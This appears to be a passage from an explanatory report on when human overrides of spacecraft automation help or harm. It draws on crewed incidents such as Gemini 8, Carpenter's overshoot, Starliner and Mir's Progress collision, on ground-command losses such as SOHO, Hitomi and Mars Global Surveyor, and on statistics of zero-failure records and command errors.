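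Both studies are indirect evidence about spacecraft, because they measure average performance on tasks where people usually judge every case, while a crew might override a spacecraft once in a career. An override can also be worthwhile even if the software flies better than the crew on average, as long as the crew can recognise the rare flights on which it is failing. The experiments are closer to a design in which the crew must approve every step, and their results are a reason to be cautious about that design.

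*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits Apollo's P66 program, in which the commander chose where to land and the computer ran the engine. But the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### How little a clean record proves

All of this assumes that someone knows *p*. For a new spacecraft nobody does, and this is the strongest reason to keep an override.

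If the automation has a chance *p* of failing on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures one time in 20. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and for more than about 30 flights it is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster during surgery.

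| Flights without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14%, or 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,500 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |

Twenty flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate almost 70 times the break-even point in the invented example. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 flights without a failure, and the Shuttle flew only 135 times in three decades. If the company keeps changing the software, it would need even more flights, because flights with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

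An engineer who insists on an override for a new vehicle can therefore be acting rationally, even if people also like having control for other reasons. Several people Smith and colleagues interviewed planned to keep new robots under closer human control at first.

The rule applies equally to human control. Shuttle crews landed safely on all 133 flights that reached the runway, which rules out only a failure rate above about 1 in 45. A new craft's manual controls are untested too. If crews made 20 false interventions without causing a loss, *h* could still be as high as 14%, which would move the break-even point from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 180.

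Designers also shouldn't use the upper limit in the test as though it were the most likely value of *p*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and recommend combining the record with everything else known. For a spacecraft, that would include ground tests, simulations and flights of similar craft.

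One standard way to do this is to treat the earlier evidence as equivalent to *a* failures and *b* successes. After *n* clean flights, the average estimate of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). If *d*, *f* and *h* are fixed, this average is the value of *p* to use in the test, because the override's net benefit changes in proportion to *p*.

Suppose two engineers have watched the same 20 clean flights. One gives the earlier tests almost no weight (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) and estimates *p* at 1 in 22, so the override in the invented example is clearly worth having. The other treats the tests as equivalent to a thousand flights with one failure (*a* = 1, *b* = 999) and estimates *p* at 1 in 1,020, so the same override would do more harm than good. They agree about the flights and about human abilities, and differ only over how well tests predict performance in space. NASA's auditors raised much the same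 issue when they questioned whether Dragon's record justified a similar waiver for Starship.

More flights would gradually bring the two engineers closer to agreement, but only if the crews let the automation do the job. The Apollo commanders never let it handle touchdown.

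## Have crews made flights safer by taking control?

Crews have rarely had to take over a spacecraft, so there are too few cases to calculate *d*, *f* and *h* from the outcomes. Individual flights still show what makes a takeover succeed or fail, but it is hard to judge what would have happened if the crew had left the controls alone.

### Two early rescues

On 16 March 1966, about half an hour after Neil Armstrong made the first docking in orbit, Gemini 8 and its target, an uncrewed Agena rocket stage, began to roll. The Agena's control system was supposed to hold the pair steady. Armstrong stopped the roll with Gemini's thrusters, but it started again. He and David Scott were out of radio contact with the ground. They suspected the Agena was at fault, and after about 15 minutes they undocked from it.

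The trouble was actually in Gemini, where an electrical fault kept one thruster firing. The same torque spins up a craft faster if the craft has a lower moment of inertia, or resistance to turning. Undocking removed the Agena's share of that resistance, so Gemini spun faster. It reached about one turn a second, and the astronauts' vision began to blur. Armstrong shut off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry, using about three-quarters of that set's propellant. Mission rules then required the crew to come home early, and the planned three-day flight ended after less than 11 hours.

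If Armstrong had done nothing, both men would probably have passed out, perhaps within a minute or two of undocking, and died. He misdiagnosed the fault but still stopped the spin, because the second set of thrusters could stop it whatever the cause. An override that works without a diagnosis should have a higher *d* than one that depends on finding the fault.

Fault-protection software might have done even better than the crew. It could have detected that a thruster was firing without a command and cut the thruster's power within seconds, before the crew undocked. Gemini had no such software, so the flight is better evidence for having an astronaut in that spacecraft than in one built today.

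Gordon Cooper had much more time to respond on the last Mercury flight, in May 1963. More than five hours before landing, a light wrongly indicated that the capsule had begun to re-enter. About an orbit before the braking burn, a short circuit cut power to the automatic control system, which was supposed to point the capsule for the burn and steady it on the way down. Cooper lined the capsule up by eye, using the horizon and marks on the window. He timed the burn with a wristwatch and a countdown that John Glenn radioed from a ship, and landed about seven kilometres from the recovery carrier.

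An empty capsule with the same fault would have had nothing to point it. Controllers could have commanded the braking rockets to fire, but the capsule might have been pointing in any direction. Manual control worked well because it shared little with the failed system. Cooper's manual thrusters had their own fuel and mechanical linkages, and the window needed no electricity. NASA favours the same kind of independence in its current standard.

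### Carpenter's overshoot

On 24 May 1962, Scott Carpenter landed about 400 kilometres past his target. The automatic control system's horizon sensor was giving false readings. Carpenter had also wasted fuel by turning the capsule often for experiments and photographs, and by more than once leaving two control systems on together, so that one movement of the hand controller drew fuel from both. On the last orbit he stopped to study glowing particles outside the window and fell behind with his preparations. When the automatic system failed to hold the right attitude for the braking burn, he had to take over in a hurry.

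The capsule was pointing about 25 degrees to one side when the rockets fired, so only about 91% of their thrust (cos 25°) acted against the direction of travel. The burn also began about three seconds late, and a capsule in orbit travels almost eight kilometres a second. NASA's reconstruction divided the overshoot roughly as follows.

| Cause | Distance added |
|---|---|
| Capsule pointing to one side | 280 km |
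| Braking rockets weaker than expected | 95 km |
| Burn three seconds late | 25 km |

Carpenter then ran out of fuel during the descent, and the capsule swung so badly that he released the small stabilising parachute early.

Some of Carpenter's superiors blamed him for all of this, which was partly unfair. The faulty sensor would have pointed the capsule the wrong way even with nobody aboard. The automatic sequence also failed to fire the rockets, apparently because the capsule was outside its attitude limits, so Carpenter pressed the button himself. He needed to take over at the end. The harm came mostly from the hours before, when he used up fuel and time that would have made the takeover easier.

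NASA responded by adding a switch that disabled the larger thrusters during manual flying. Walter Schirra had the switch on the next flight, in October 1962, and returned with plenty of fuel. A designer can apparently reduce the harm a pilot does without taking away the pilot's control.

### Starliner's failed thrusters

As Starliner approached the space station with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 6 June 2024, the capsule's fault protection shut down five thrusters. NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, describes the result as a temporary loss of control in six degrees of freedom (three directions of movement and three of rotation). The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) explains that Starliner could not move forward, toward the station, and had only degraded control of pitch and yaw. According to NASA's report, the capsule was "no longer capable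 of docking" until some of the thrusters were working again.

Controllers called off the planned docking and held the capsule outside the station's 200-metre Keep Out Sphere, SpaceNews reported. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* reports that Wilmore flew by hand while Williams test-fired the problem thrusters, and that they needed a second round of firings before the capsule could continue. According to NASA, the tests brought back four of the five thrusters, which gave Starliner the fault tolerance it needed to approach. The software then flew the docking, more than an hour late.

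Of the two interventions people made here, switching the thrusters back on is the one that clearly mattered. A rule that shuts down a weak thruster makes sense while there are spares, but by then a weak thruster was better than none. In its report, NASA praised the decision to continue, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster trouble worse and increased the risk to the crew's lives. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the crew and controllers had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules, and that the mission could have ended very differently if they had not recovered the thrusters.

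The benefit of the manual flying is less clear. The crew flew by hand for about an hour that day, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), and Wilmore praised the handling even with five thrusters offline. But Axios' *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with ISS in first crewed mission* (2024) describes this as a piloting demonstration, so the failures may not have been the only reason the crew took over. Manual control kept the capsule steady during the tests, but it is unknown whether the software could have done the same with the remaining thrusters.

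The investigators found that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns (reproduced in SpaceQ, 2026), although frequent firing puts more demand on the thrusters. The probable causes they listed included the thruster firings requested by the guidance and control system, propellant turning to vapour, and swollen valve parts that restricted propellant flow.

In September 2024 Starliner's software flew it home without a crew because NASA did not trust the thrusters enough to put astronauts aboard. During the descent a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one working thruster for its axis of control. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed a crew. An astronaut flying manually could not have prevented this, because manual control uses the same thrusters.

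### Docking by hand

Early Soviet crews had less control over their craft than American crews, but docking was an exception. In October 1968 an automatic system brought Georgy Beregovoi's Soyuz 3 to within about 200 metres of the uncrewed Soyuz 2, and Beregovoi then took over, as planned. He was on his first orbit, and the craft were on the night side of the Earth, out of reach of Soviet ground stations. He had to judge Soyuz 2's orientation from a pattern of lights, but he misread it and approached with his craft rolled about half a turn from the correct alignment. Soyuz 2's automatic system reacted to the misalignment by turning away, and Beregovoi used most of his docking propellant trying to follow.

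Nobody was hurt, but the docking failed. The automatic system would probably have succeeded, as it had already joined two pairs of uncrewed Soyuz craft, in October 1967 and April 1968. Beregovoi took control because the planners had given him the job, not because he decided on the spot to distrust the system. They had also scheduled the docking in the dark, before he had time to get used to weightlessness. In January 1969 Vladimir Shatalov docked Soyuz 4 with Soyuz 5 by hand on his third day in orbit, with ground stations in range.

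Crews also gained a way to dock spacecraft remotely. With TORU, a Russian remote-control system, a cosmonaut in the station steers an approaching cargo ship with hand controllers while watching video from the ship's camera. In 1994, Progress M-24 failed to dock automatically with the Russian space station Mir, then bumped into the station on a second automatic attempt. A few days later, Yuri Malenchenko saved the cargo by docking the ship with TORU.

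Three years later the same equipment contributed to the worst collision in space station history. The automatic docking system, Kurs, came from Ukraine and had become expensive, so Russian managers wanted to know whether crews could do without it. A first test in March 1997 failed when the crew lost the camera picture, and the cargo ship flew past Mir. In the second test, on 25 June, Vasily Tsibliyev flew Progress M-34 from several kilometres away without the range and speed measurements that Kurs normally supplied.

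He had to judge the distance largely from how big Mir looked on the screen. An object of width *w* at a distance *r* fills an angle of about *w*/*r*, and if the camera approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at about *wv*/*r*². Suppose the visible part of the station was 30 metres wide and the ship was closing at three metres per second. At one kilometre, the image would widen by only 0.005 degrees a second. At 100 metres, it would widen by 0.5 degrees a second, but the ship would then be about half a minute from impact. A pilot relying on the picture can easily notice too late that the ship is coming in too fast.

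Tsibliyev braked too late. Progress hit the Spektr module, damaged a solar panel and punctured the hull. Tsibliyev and his crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, had to cut cables running through the hatch before they could seal the module off, and Mir lost much of its power. Russian officials at first blamed the crew. But Tsibliyev had not practised recently on a proper simulator, and the test's designers had taken away the information he most needed. If Kurs had been on, Progress would very probably have docked as usual.

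In both the Soyuz 3 and Progress M-34 failures, the crew was following the flight plan. Neither case involved an astronaut who panicked and took control from working software, which is what P4 feared satellite operators would do. A rule telling crews to trust the automation would not have prevented either failure, but planners might have prevented them by trusting it more.

### Manual docking in 2026

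TORU is still the backup for Russian cargo ships. On 22 March 2026, one of the two Kurs antennas on Progress MS-33 failed to open after launch. The ship was carrying about three tons of food, fuel and supplies. Controllers had two days to try to free the antenna and plan a manual docking. According to NASA, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev used some of that time to train on TORU aboard the station.

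Zak's timeline in *Progress MS-33* shows that the automation still flew most of the approach, including a loop around the station to line up with the port. Kud-Sverchkov tested the TORU link at about 16:05 Moscow time and took over at about 16:25, when the ship was holding its position nearby. About four minutes later, controllers cleared him to approach. They dropped a planned stop at 30 metres and had him pause briefly at three metres. The ship made contact at 16:40:47.

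NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) confirms that the cosmonaut flew the docking by hand because of the antenna. Without TORU, the Russian space agency Roscosmos might have risked an automatic docking with one antenna or given up the cargo. The takeover saved the delivery, but as far as anyone can tell it didn't save a life, since nobody was aboard the ship.

The different circumstances of this docking and the one in 1997 probably mattered more than the skill of the two cosmonauts. Kud-Sverchkov had just practised, and he took over a ship that was already close to the station and almost stationary relative to it. He could stop and wait if something looked wrong. Tsibliyev took over a distant, moving ship and had to work out for himself when to slow it down.

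Six months later, Progress MS-35 docked automatically while Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina stood by to take over. They didn't need to, and Young (2026) reported in *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* that everything went smoothly. Roscosmos still trains its crews to dock manually. In August, two cosmonauts preparing for a later flight each rehearsed four manual Progress dockings at different ports, according to Jin (2026) in *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automation fails").

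### One lever on SpaceShipTwo

On 31 October 2014 a pilot's mistake destroyed SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic's tourist flights. To slow its return, SpaceShipTwo could swing its tail upward into a position called the feather, which made it fall stably, like a shuttlecock. A lock held the tail down. Returning with the tail stuck down would have been dangerous, so the crew had to open the lock during the climb, at about 1.4 times the speed of sound, to find out in time if it was jammed.

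The copilot, Michael Alsbury, opened the lock just after the craft passed 0.8 times the speed of sound, when the craft still needed it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the forces on the tail could overpower the actuators that moved it, because Scaled Composites had not designed them to hold the tail down near the speed of sound. The tail swung up by itself, and the craft broke apart before either pilot could undo the mistake. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived with serious injuries.

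Alsbury did a routine job too early. He did not override any automation, because none was managing the lock. The NTSB attributed the mistake to time pressure, and to vibration and acceleration that he had not recently experienced. But it gave the probable cause as the company's failure to guard against the possibility that "a single human error could result in a catastrophic hazard".

Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) reported that Scaled Composites had studied how pilots might respond badly to a malfunction, but not errors that began with the pilots themselves. In terms of the break-even test, the company had considered *d* but neglected the harm a person could do to a healthy craft. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the developers had worried mainly about unlocking too late, and that no warning system guarded against unlocking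 too early, though people knew this could also be catastrophic.

The pilots may not have fully understood the danger. SpaceRef reported that investigators found only one documented discussion with the pilots about the loads on the feather near the speed of sound, and it took place more than three years before the accident. The FAA had also waived a requirement that the company's hazard analysis consider human error.

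A mechanism that kept the lock closed until the craft was fast enough would have made Alsbury's mistake harmless. Virgin Galactic added such a device to its next SpaceShipTwo. NASA's human-rating standard requires similar protection, in that a craft must survive at least one inadvertent action. However, a mechanical block could jam and keep the crew from unlocking when they need to. Designers therefore have to compare that danger with the danger of unlocking too early, and Scaled Composites had properly examined only one of the two.

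### Why success rates mislead

Soyuz and Progress craft have docked hundreds of times, but neither Roscosmos nor NASA appears to publish a count of automatic and manual attempts with their outcomes. Even a complete count would be a poor guide to which method is safer, because crews often take over only after something has gone wrong. Manual attempts could therefore have a worse record than automatic ones even if taking control made those flights safer.

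In a hypothetical example, suppose automation would complete 980 of 1,000 docking approaches and fail on the other 20. If crews take over on those 20 and succeed on 16, manual docking has an 80% success rate and looks much worse than automatic docking, even though the crews have raised the number of successful dockings from 980 to 996.

Now suppose that they also take over on ten healthy approaches, and fail on one.

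| | No takeovers | Only when the automation is failing | Also on ten healthy approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful manual dockings | none | 16 of 20 (80%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Successful dockings in total | 980 | 996 | 995 |

The success rate of manual docking has risen even though the additional takeovers did only harm, because easy approaches raise the success rate of whoever flies them. This is also a reason not to read too much into the Apollo commanders' perfect record, since most of them took over from a computer that was working well.

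For the flights on which crews took over, their contribution is the chance of success with them flying minus the chance if they had left the automation alone. The results give evidence of the first, but the second has to be estimated by reconstruction or simulation. Some flights allow a better guess than others, since Cooper's automatic system had no power and Kurs was probably fit to dock Progress M-34. A good estimate for Starliner would require simulating the approach with the same five thrusters gone and no crew aboard.

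A count would also have to put each flight in a single category, which would misclassify Starliner's. The flight would count as a success for automatic docking because the software flew the final approach and made contact, even though it could do so only after people turned four thrusters back on.

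## Do commands from the ground protect uncrewed spacecraft or endanger them?

Controllers on Earth are the only people who can override the software on an uncrewed spacecraft. They also send most of the instructions that the software carries out, so they can endanger the craft even when they don't mean to override anything. Controllers have lost healthy spacecraft this way, and have also repaired craft that seemed beyond help, including one in 1998 that they had lost earlier that year.

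### How controllers lost SOHO

Controllers lost contact with the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a European and American spacecraft, on 25 June 1998, after it had observed the Sun for two years from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. The joint investigation board found that nothing aboard had malfunctioned (NASA/ESA, 1998).

SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring its roll, the rotation around the axis that points at the Sun. Safe mode used gyro A to control the roll, gyro B warned if the craft was rolling too fast, and gyro C served the main computer. Because gyros wear out, controllers stopped gyro A when they didn't need it. If SOHO entered safe mode, its software was supposed to restart gyro A.

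On 24 June the team ran a compressed schedule it had never tried, using command sequences modified to save money, observing time and wear on the gyros. One sequence stopped gyro A but left out the command that allowed the software to restart it. Another left gyro B on a sensitive setting, so its reading was 20 times the true roll. At 23:16 Universal Time the fault protection responded to this false reading by putting SOHO into safe mode.

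The controllers corrected gyro B but didn't notice that gyro A had stopped. About two hours later they began to bring SOHO out of safe mode. Every gyro drifts: it reads a slight rotation even when the craft is still, and the computer subtracts the known drift from each reading. Gyro A now read zero, so the subtraction produced an apparent roll of about 0.6 degrees an hour. After 15 minutes this had added up to roughly 0.15 degrees, and the computer fired thrusters to correct it. This made SOHO roll, but gyro A still read zero, so the thrusters kept firing. Gyro B detected the roll, and at 02:35 SOHO entered safe mode again.

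The controllers now had one gyro showing a roll and another showing none. They decided gyro B was faulty and switched it off, although its reading was correct. This false intervention removed the only protection against a fast roll. The rules required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody held one. When the team tried again to leave safe mode, SOHO spun up unchecked. By 04:38 it was turning too fast for safe mode to control, and its signal disappeared six minutes later.

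The controllers could have saved SOHO at any time during those five hours by checking whether gyro A was spinning. The designers had built safe mode to protect the craft for at least 48 hours, but the controllers started their second recovery 46 minutes after the second alarm. They had taken a similar shortcut in March, which set off another alarm but did no lasting damage. The board blamed a small, overloaded team and managers who put the return to science ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Requiring the controllers to wait would probably have saved SOHO without giving the software more autonomy.

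### Hitomi's two errors

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. Japan's space agency, JAXA, had spent ¥31 billion (about $286 million) on it, according to Scientific American. Hitomi also tried to stop a rotation that didn't exist, but here the trouble started with the onboard software.

JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains that the satellite measured its rotation with gyros and estimated their error with a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. After each turn to a new target, the software reset this estimate, which jumped and then settled as star tracker data arrived. At about 04:10 Japanese time, the star tracker apparently dropped out just after the reset, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The computer calculated that the motionless satellite was turning. It tried to stop the turn with the reaction wheels,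 which rotate the craft by changing speed, and this set Hitomi turning.

The star tracker soon recovered and measured the attitude correctly, but the software was designed to reject its readings if they differed from the computer's own estimate by more than one degree. The difference grew by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed one degree in less than three minutes. Hitomi's Sun sensor could have revealed the error. JAXA had left it out of the automatic check because its useful field of view was too narrow, and false alarms would have interrupted observations.

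Hitomi's designers had considered an automatic alarm for this situation but decided that controllers could watch for it instead. JAXA did not properly explain the procedure to them. Ground stations picked up Hitomi three times between 05:49 and 10:04, and each time its telemetry showed the wrong attitude, but nobody corrected it.

Shortly after the last contact, the wheels reached their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This mode should have stopped the rotation, found the Sun and waited for help. But controllers had uploaded faulty thruster settings on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a boom that changed its balance. An operator at a support company had copied numbers from one software tool to another without knowing that negative numbers had to be entered as positive in the second tool. The operator had never done this task and had no manual. Nobody checked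 the settings in the simulator, and JAXA approved the upload without noticing that the check had been skipped.

The thrusters therefore made Hitomi spin faster. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute, and both probably broke off at around 10:40.

The software's error put Hitomi into safe mode, which would probably have rescued it if the settings had been correct. Without that error, the bad settings would have had no effect until another fault triggered the same mode. It is therefore misleading to attribute the loss to only people or only automation.

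### Commands that did their damage later

A command from the ground meant to correct a minor discrepancy led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor after about nine years in orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to September 2005, when controllers updated the same antenna setting in two redundant systems with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but in June 2006 they tried to remove it and wrote the new values to the wrong memory addresses. This erased the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

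Nothing happened until 2 November, when a routine command drove a solar panel against its stop. The fault protection treated the panel as jammed and turned the spacecraft to an emergency attitude that exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software registered the heat as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not power the spacecraft alone. Controllers couldn't see any of this because the antenna was pointing away from Earth. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

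The team had followed its procedures. NASA's *Report reveals likely causes of Mars spacecraft loss* adds that the spacecraft's programmed safety response did not check whether its new orientation would overheat anything. Better procedures or better fault protection might have saved the spacecraft.

The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars when it missed a scheduled contact on 2 September 1988. According to a mission page from UFRGS, a Brazilian university, controllers traced the loss to software they had uploaded on 29 or 30 August, which switched off the probe's attitude-control thrusters. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. By most accounts, somebody had left out a character, and the computer that should have checked the command was out of order.

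| Spacecraft | When controllers sent the mistake | What it disabled | Time until they lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phobos 1 | 29–30 August 1988 | Attitude thrusters | 3 to 4 days |
| SOHO | 24 June 1998 | Restart of the gyro that safe mode needed | Less than a day |
| Mars Global Surveyor | June 2006 | Solar panel limits and emergency antenna direction | 5 months |
| Hitomi | 28 February 2016 | Thruster control in safe mode | 4 weeks |

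On every craft except Phobos 1, the mistake damaged something needed mainly in an emergency, so there was little sign of trouble during normal operations. The European rule requiring two commands for critical actions doesn't help much when operators intend to send a file but don't know it contains a wrong number. To catch the error, they have to simulate the emergency mode with the new settings.

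Two other commands pointed antennas the wrong way, and one of them ended a mission. In November 1982 controllers sent the Viking 1 lander new battery-charging software, which overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. The lander had worked on Mars for more than six years, and controllers never heard from it again. On 21 July 2023 a command turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. Controllers transmitted a correction at high power, and the craft responded on 4 August. If the correction had failed, Voyager 2 would have automatically reset its orientation in October, allowing contact to resume.

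The Israeli lander Beresheet is the closest case to a hurried override. During its descent to the Moon on 11 April 2019, one of its two units for measuring acceleration and rotation stopped working. Controllers had only minutes to decide what to do, and they sent a command to restart the unit. The command interacted with the rest of the computer in a way they hadn't anticipated. SpaceIL, the organisation behind the lander, concluded that the command had probably set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine, which came back on too late to prevent a crash. The second unit was still working, so Beresheet might have landed if the controllers had done nothing.

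### What controllers have rescued

The engineers who recovered SOHO needed some luck. Vandenbussche explains in *SOHO's Recovery* that the spinning craft's axis stayed pointed in nearly the same direction as it travelled around the Sun, so about 90 days after the accident, sunlight would fall on its solar panels for half of each rotation. The team had until about mid-November before SOHO began to drift out of its orbit.

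On 23 July the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico bounced a radar signal off SOHO, and a NASA dish in California picked up the echo. It showed that the craft was where the engineers expected and was turning about once a minute. On 3 August they heard short bursts of its radio signal. The batteries were too weak to keep the charger switched on, so the team sent the "on" command over and over. On 8 August, after ten hours of this, SOHO sent its first readable telemetry.

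SOHO's fuel had frozen. Its batteries would charge only if it used less than 67 watts, but its radio system needed 105, so the team had to alternate between charging and other work. The team spent 16 days thawing the fuel tank, then started on the pipes. On 16 September SOHO turned back to the Sun, and by 5 November all its instruments were in use again. ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) noted that the craft no longer had a spare roll gyro. When the last gyro failed later that year, engineers wrote software to fly SOHO without gyros, and it went on observing for more than 25 years.

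No fault protection could have rescued SOHO, because the rescue took radio telescopes, new calculations and software that nobody had thought of writing before. But the controllers had caused the damage, so the rescue isn't evidence that SOHO was safer with them than without them.

The Mars rover Spirit is better evidence that commands from the ground can protect a spacecraft. On 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing, it stopped sending useful data. It had stored so many files that its computer ran out of working memory while trying to load the directory. The rover automatically restarted more than 60 times, hitting the same failure each time. It also stayed awake at night, which drained its batteries. Controllers commanded it to start without its file storage, then deleted files and reformatted the storage. Spirit worked for another six years.

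Its twin, Opportunity, had memory trouble ten years later. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), controllers reformatted the memory in September 2014, traced the fault to one of seven memory banks, and by May 2015 were running the rover without that kind of memory. NASA had designed Opportunity to last 90 Martian days, and it was still driving in October 2017.

Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data in November 2023. Engineers found that one chip in a computer from the 1970s had failed, and some of the software was lost. No single free section of memory was large enough for the missing code, so they divided it, stored the pieces in different places and adjusted the software so that the pieces still worked together. Each command took 22.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long to return. Usable engineering data returned in April 2024, and all four working science instruments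 were sending data by June.

The star tracker on Deep Space 1, a NASA test spacecraft, failed in November 1999. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* records that controllers sent new software so that the spacecraft could navigate with its science camera instead.

Each of these craft could survive for longer than people needed to notice the fault, work out the cause and get a command through. Voyager 1 could tolerate a delay of almost two days per exchange because it was coasting through empty space. Spirit had only days of battery power to spare, but its signal delay was only minutes. Some craft survive the fault but still can't be rescued. NASA lost contact with STEREO-B, another Sun-observing craft, in October 2014. It was already spinning out of control, and according to NASA's incident list, attempts to recover it increased the spin because a propellant valve had frozen.

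### When automation failed and the ground could not help

In April 2005 a NASA spacecraft hit a satellite in low Earth orbit, and controllers could do nothing to prevent it. The Demonstration for Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, unrelated to the later mission that hit an asteroid) was supposed to approach an old satellite, manoeuvre around it and leave without human help. Its navigation software repeatedly reset itself because its estimated and measured positions differed too much. Each reset introduced a velocity reading from a satellite-navigation receiver that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. DART used too much propellant and missed the point where it should have started using its most accurate distance sensor. It then ran into the satellite at about 1.5 metres per second.

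Both craft survived. DART had no means of receiving commands, so its controllers could only watch. Its designers chose to build it that way; signal delay did not prevent them from including a simple command to back away. The collision-avoidance function did not help because it used the same faulty position data.

Controllers on Earth could not have saved ESA's Schiaparelli Mars lander, because its signals took almost ten minutes to reach them. On 19 October 2016 the lander was descending under its parachute when it swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range for about a second. The software treated this reading as accurate and miscalculated which way the lander was pointing. It combined that result with radar data and calculated an altitude below the ground. It then released the parachute and fired the braking engines for three seconds instead of about 30, and Schiaparelli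 fell from nearly four kilometres up. Any person would have rejected a negative altitude, but a simple check in the software could have rejected it too.

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander on 25 April 2023. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, its radar correctly measured a sudden jump in altitude of about three kilometres. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the radar from then on. The lander was still about five kilometres up when the software calculated that it had reached the surface. It continued to descend slowly until its propellant ran out, and then fell. The company had changed the landing site after finalising the software's design, and its simulations had not adequately covered the new terrain. Controllers were only 1.3 light-seconds away, but to save the lander they would have had to realise that the radar was right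 and send a correction that nobody had prepared.

When two measurements disagreed on SOHO, its controllers threw out the correct one. Software made the same mistake on Hitomi and Hakuto-R. Replacing a person with a program, or a program with a person, doesn't solve this problem unless the replacement can better tell which sensor is wrong.

NASA's incident list attributes the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to software that mistook the deployment of the lander's legs for touchdown and shut off the engine too early. It also records that a computer error made the lunar probe Clementine fire its thrusters until the fuel ran out in 1994. Russia's Phobos-Grunt never fired the engines that should have sent it to Mars in 2011. R&D World reported at the time that engineers had three days to reset its program before the batteries died, but they failed to regain control. A few days may be enough time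 to write a fix, but the craft must also be able to receive it.

During Starliner's uncrewed test in December 2019, the automation failed and controllers on the ground rescued the capsule. It had taken the wrong time from its rocket, so its clock was 11 hours off. It missed the burn that should have put it in the right orbit and wasted propellant on overly precise pointing. Controllers noticed, but the poor radio link delayed their commands, and by the time they got the capsule into a stable orbit, it had too little propellant left to reach the station. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said that astronauts aboard could have taken over and might still have docked. This is plausible, because they would have seen that the engines hadn't fired and wouldn't have needed the radio to fire them. But NASA planned to fly astronauts in the capsule, so it had an interest in reassuring people about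 it.

A crew probably could not have done anything about the second fault. After the clock error, engineers searched the rest of the software and found that it would fire the wrong thrusters once the capsule separated from its service module. The module might then have bumped into the capsule and damaged its heat shield. The engineers sent a correction a few hours before landing.

### How often controllers make mistakes

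NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has studied its controllers' mistakes for decades. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 anomaly reports that the Voyager and Magellan teams filed between 1977 and 1991, and classified 38% of them, about 600, as human error. Yet NASA lost none of the three spacecraft in those years. The 38% is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often commands were wrong or what share of spacecraft losses people caused.

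Later work tried to estimate that chance. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives the laboratory's definition of a command file error, which covers a mistake in a file that controllers send to a spacecraft, a mistake in preparing or delivering the file, and a failure to send a file that the craft needed. A harmless error counts the same as one that ends a mission.

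Meshkat, in *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, estimated the probability of such an error on one project:

| Phase of the mission | Probability of a command error |
|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.78% |
| Average | 1.65% |
| Early phase or critical events | 1.84% |

These figures come from a model of how training, software, workload and other factors lead to mistakes, not from observed rates. If each file independently has the modeled chance *p* of an error, the chance of at least one error among *n* files is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 files, that is about 54% during cruise and 84% during early or critical operations. Even careful teams should therefore expect mistakes and need a spacecraft that can survive them.

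Meshkat also compared monthly errors with the teams' workload. The number of errors correlated most strongly with the number of files (0.57) and the novelty of the operations (0.53), and less with the number of individual commands (0.31). Together, files and novelty accounted for about 40% of the variation in errors. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) reports that most errors combined human mistakes with weaknesses in hardware, software or procedures, and that engineers were using the findings while designing a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa.

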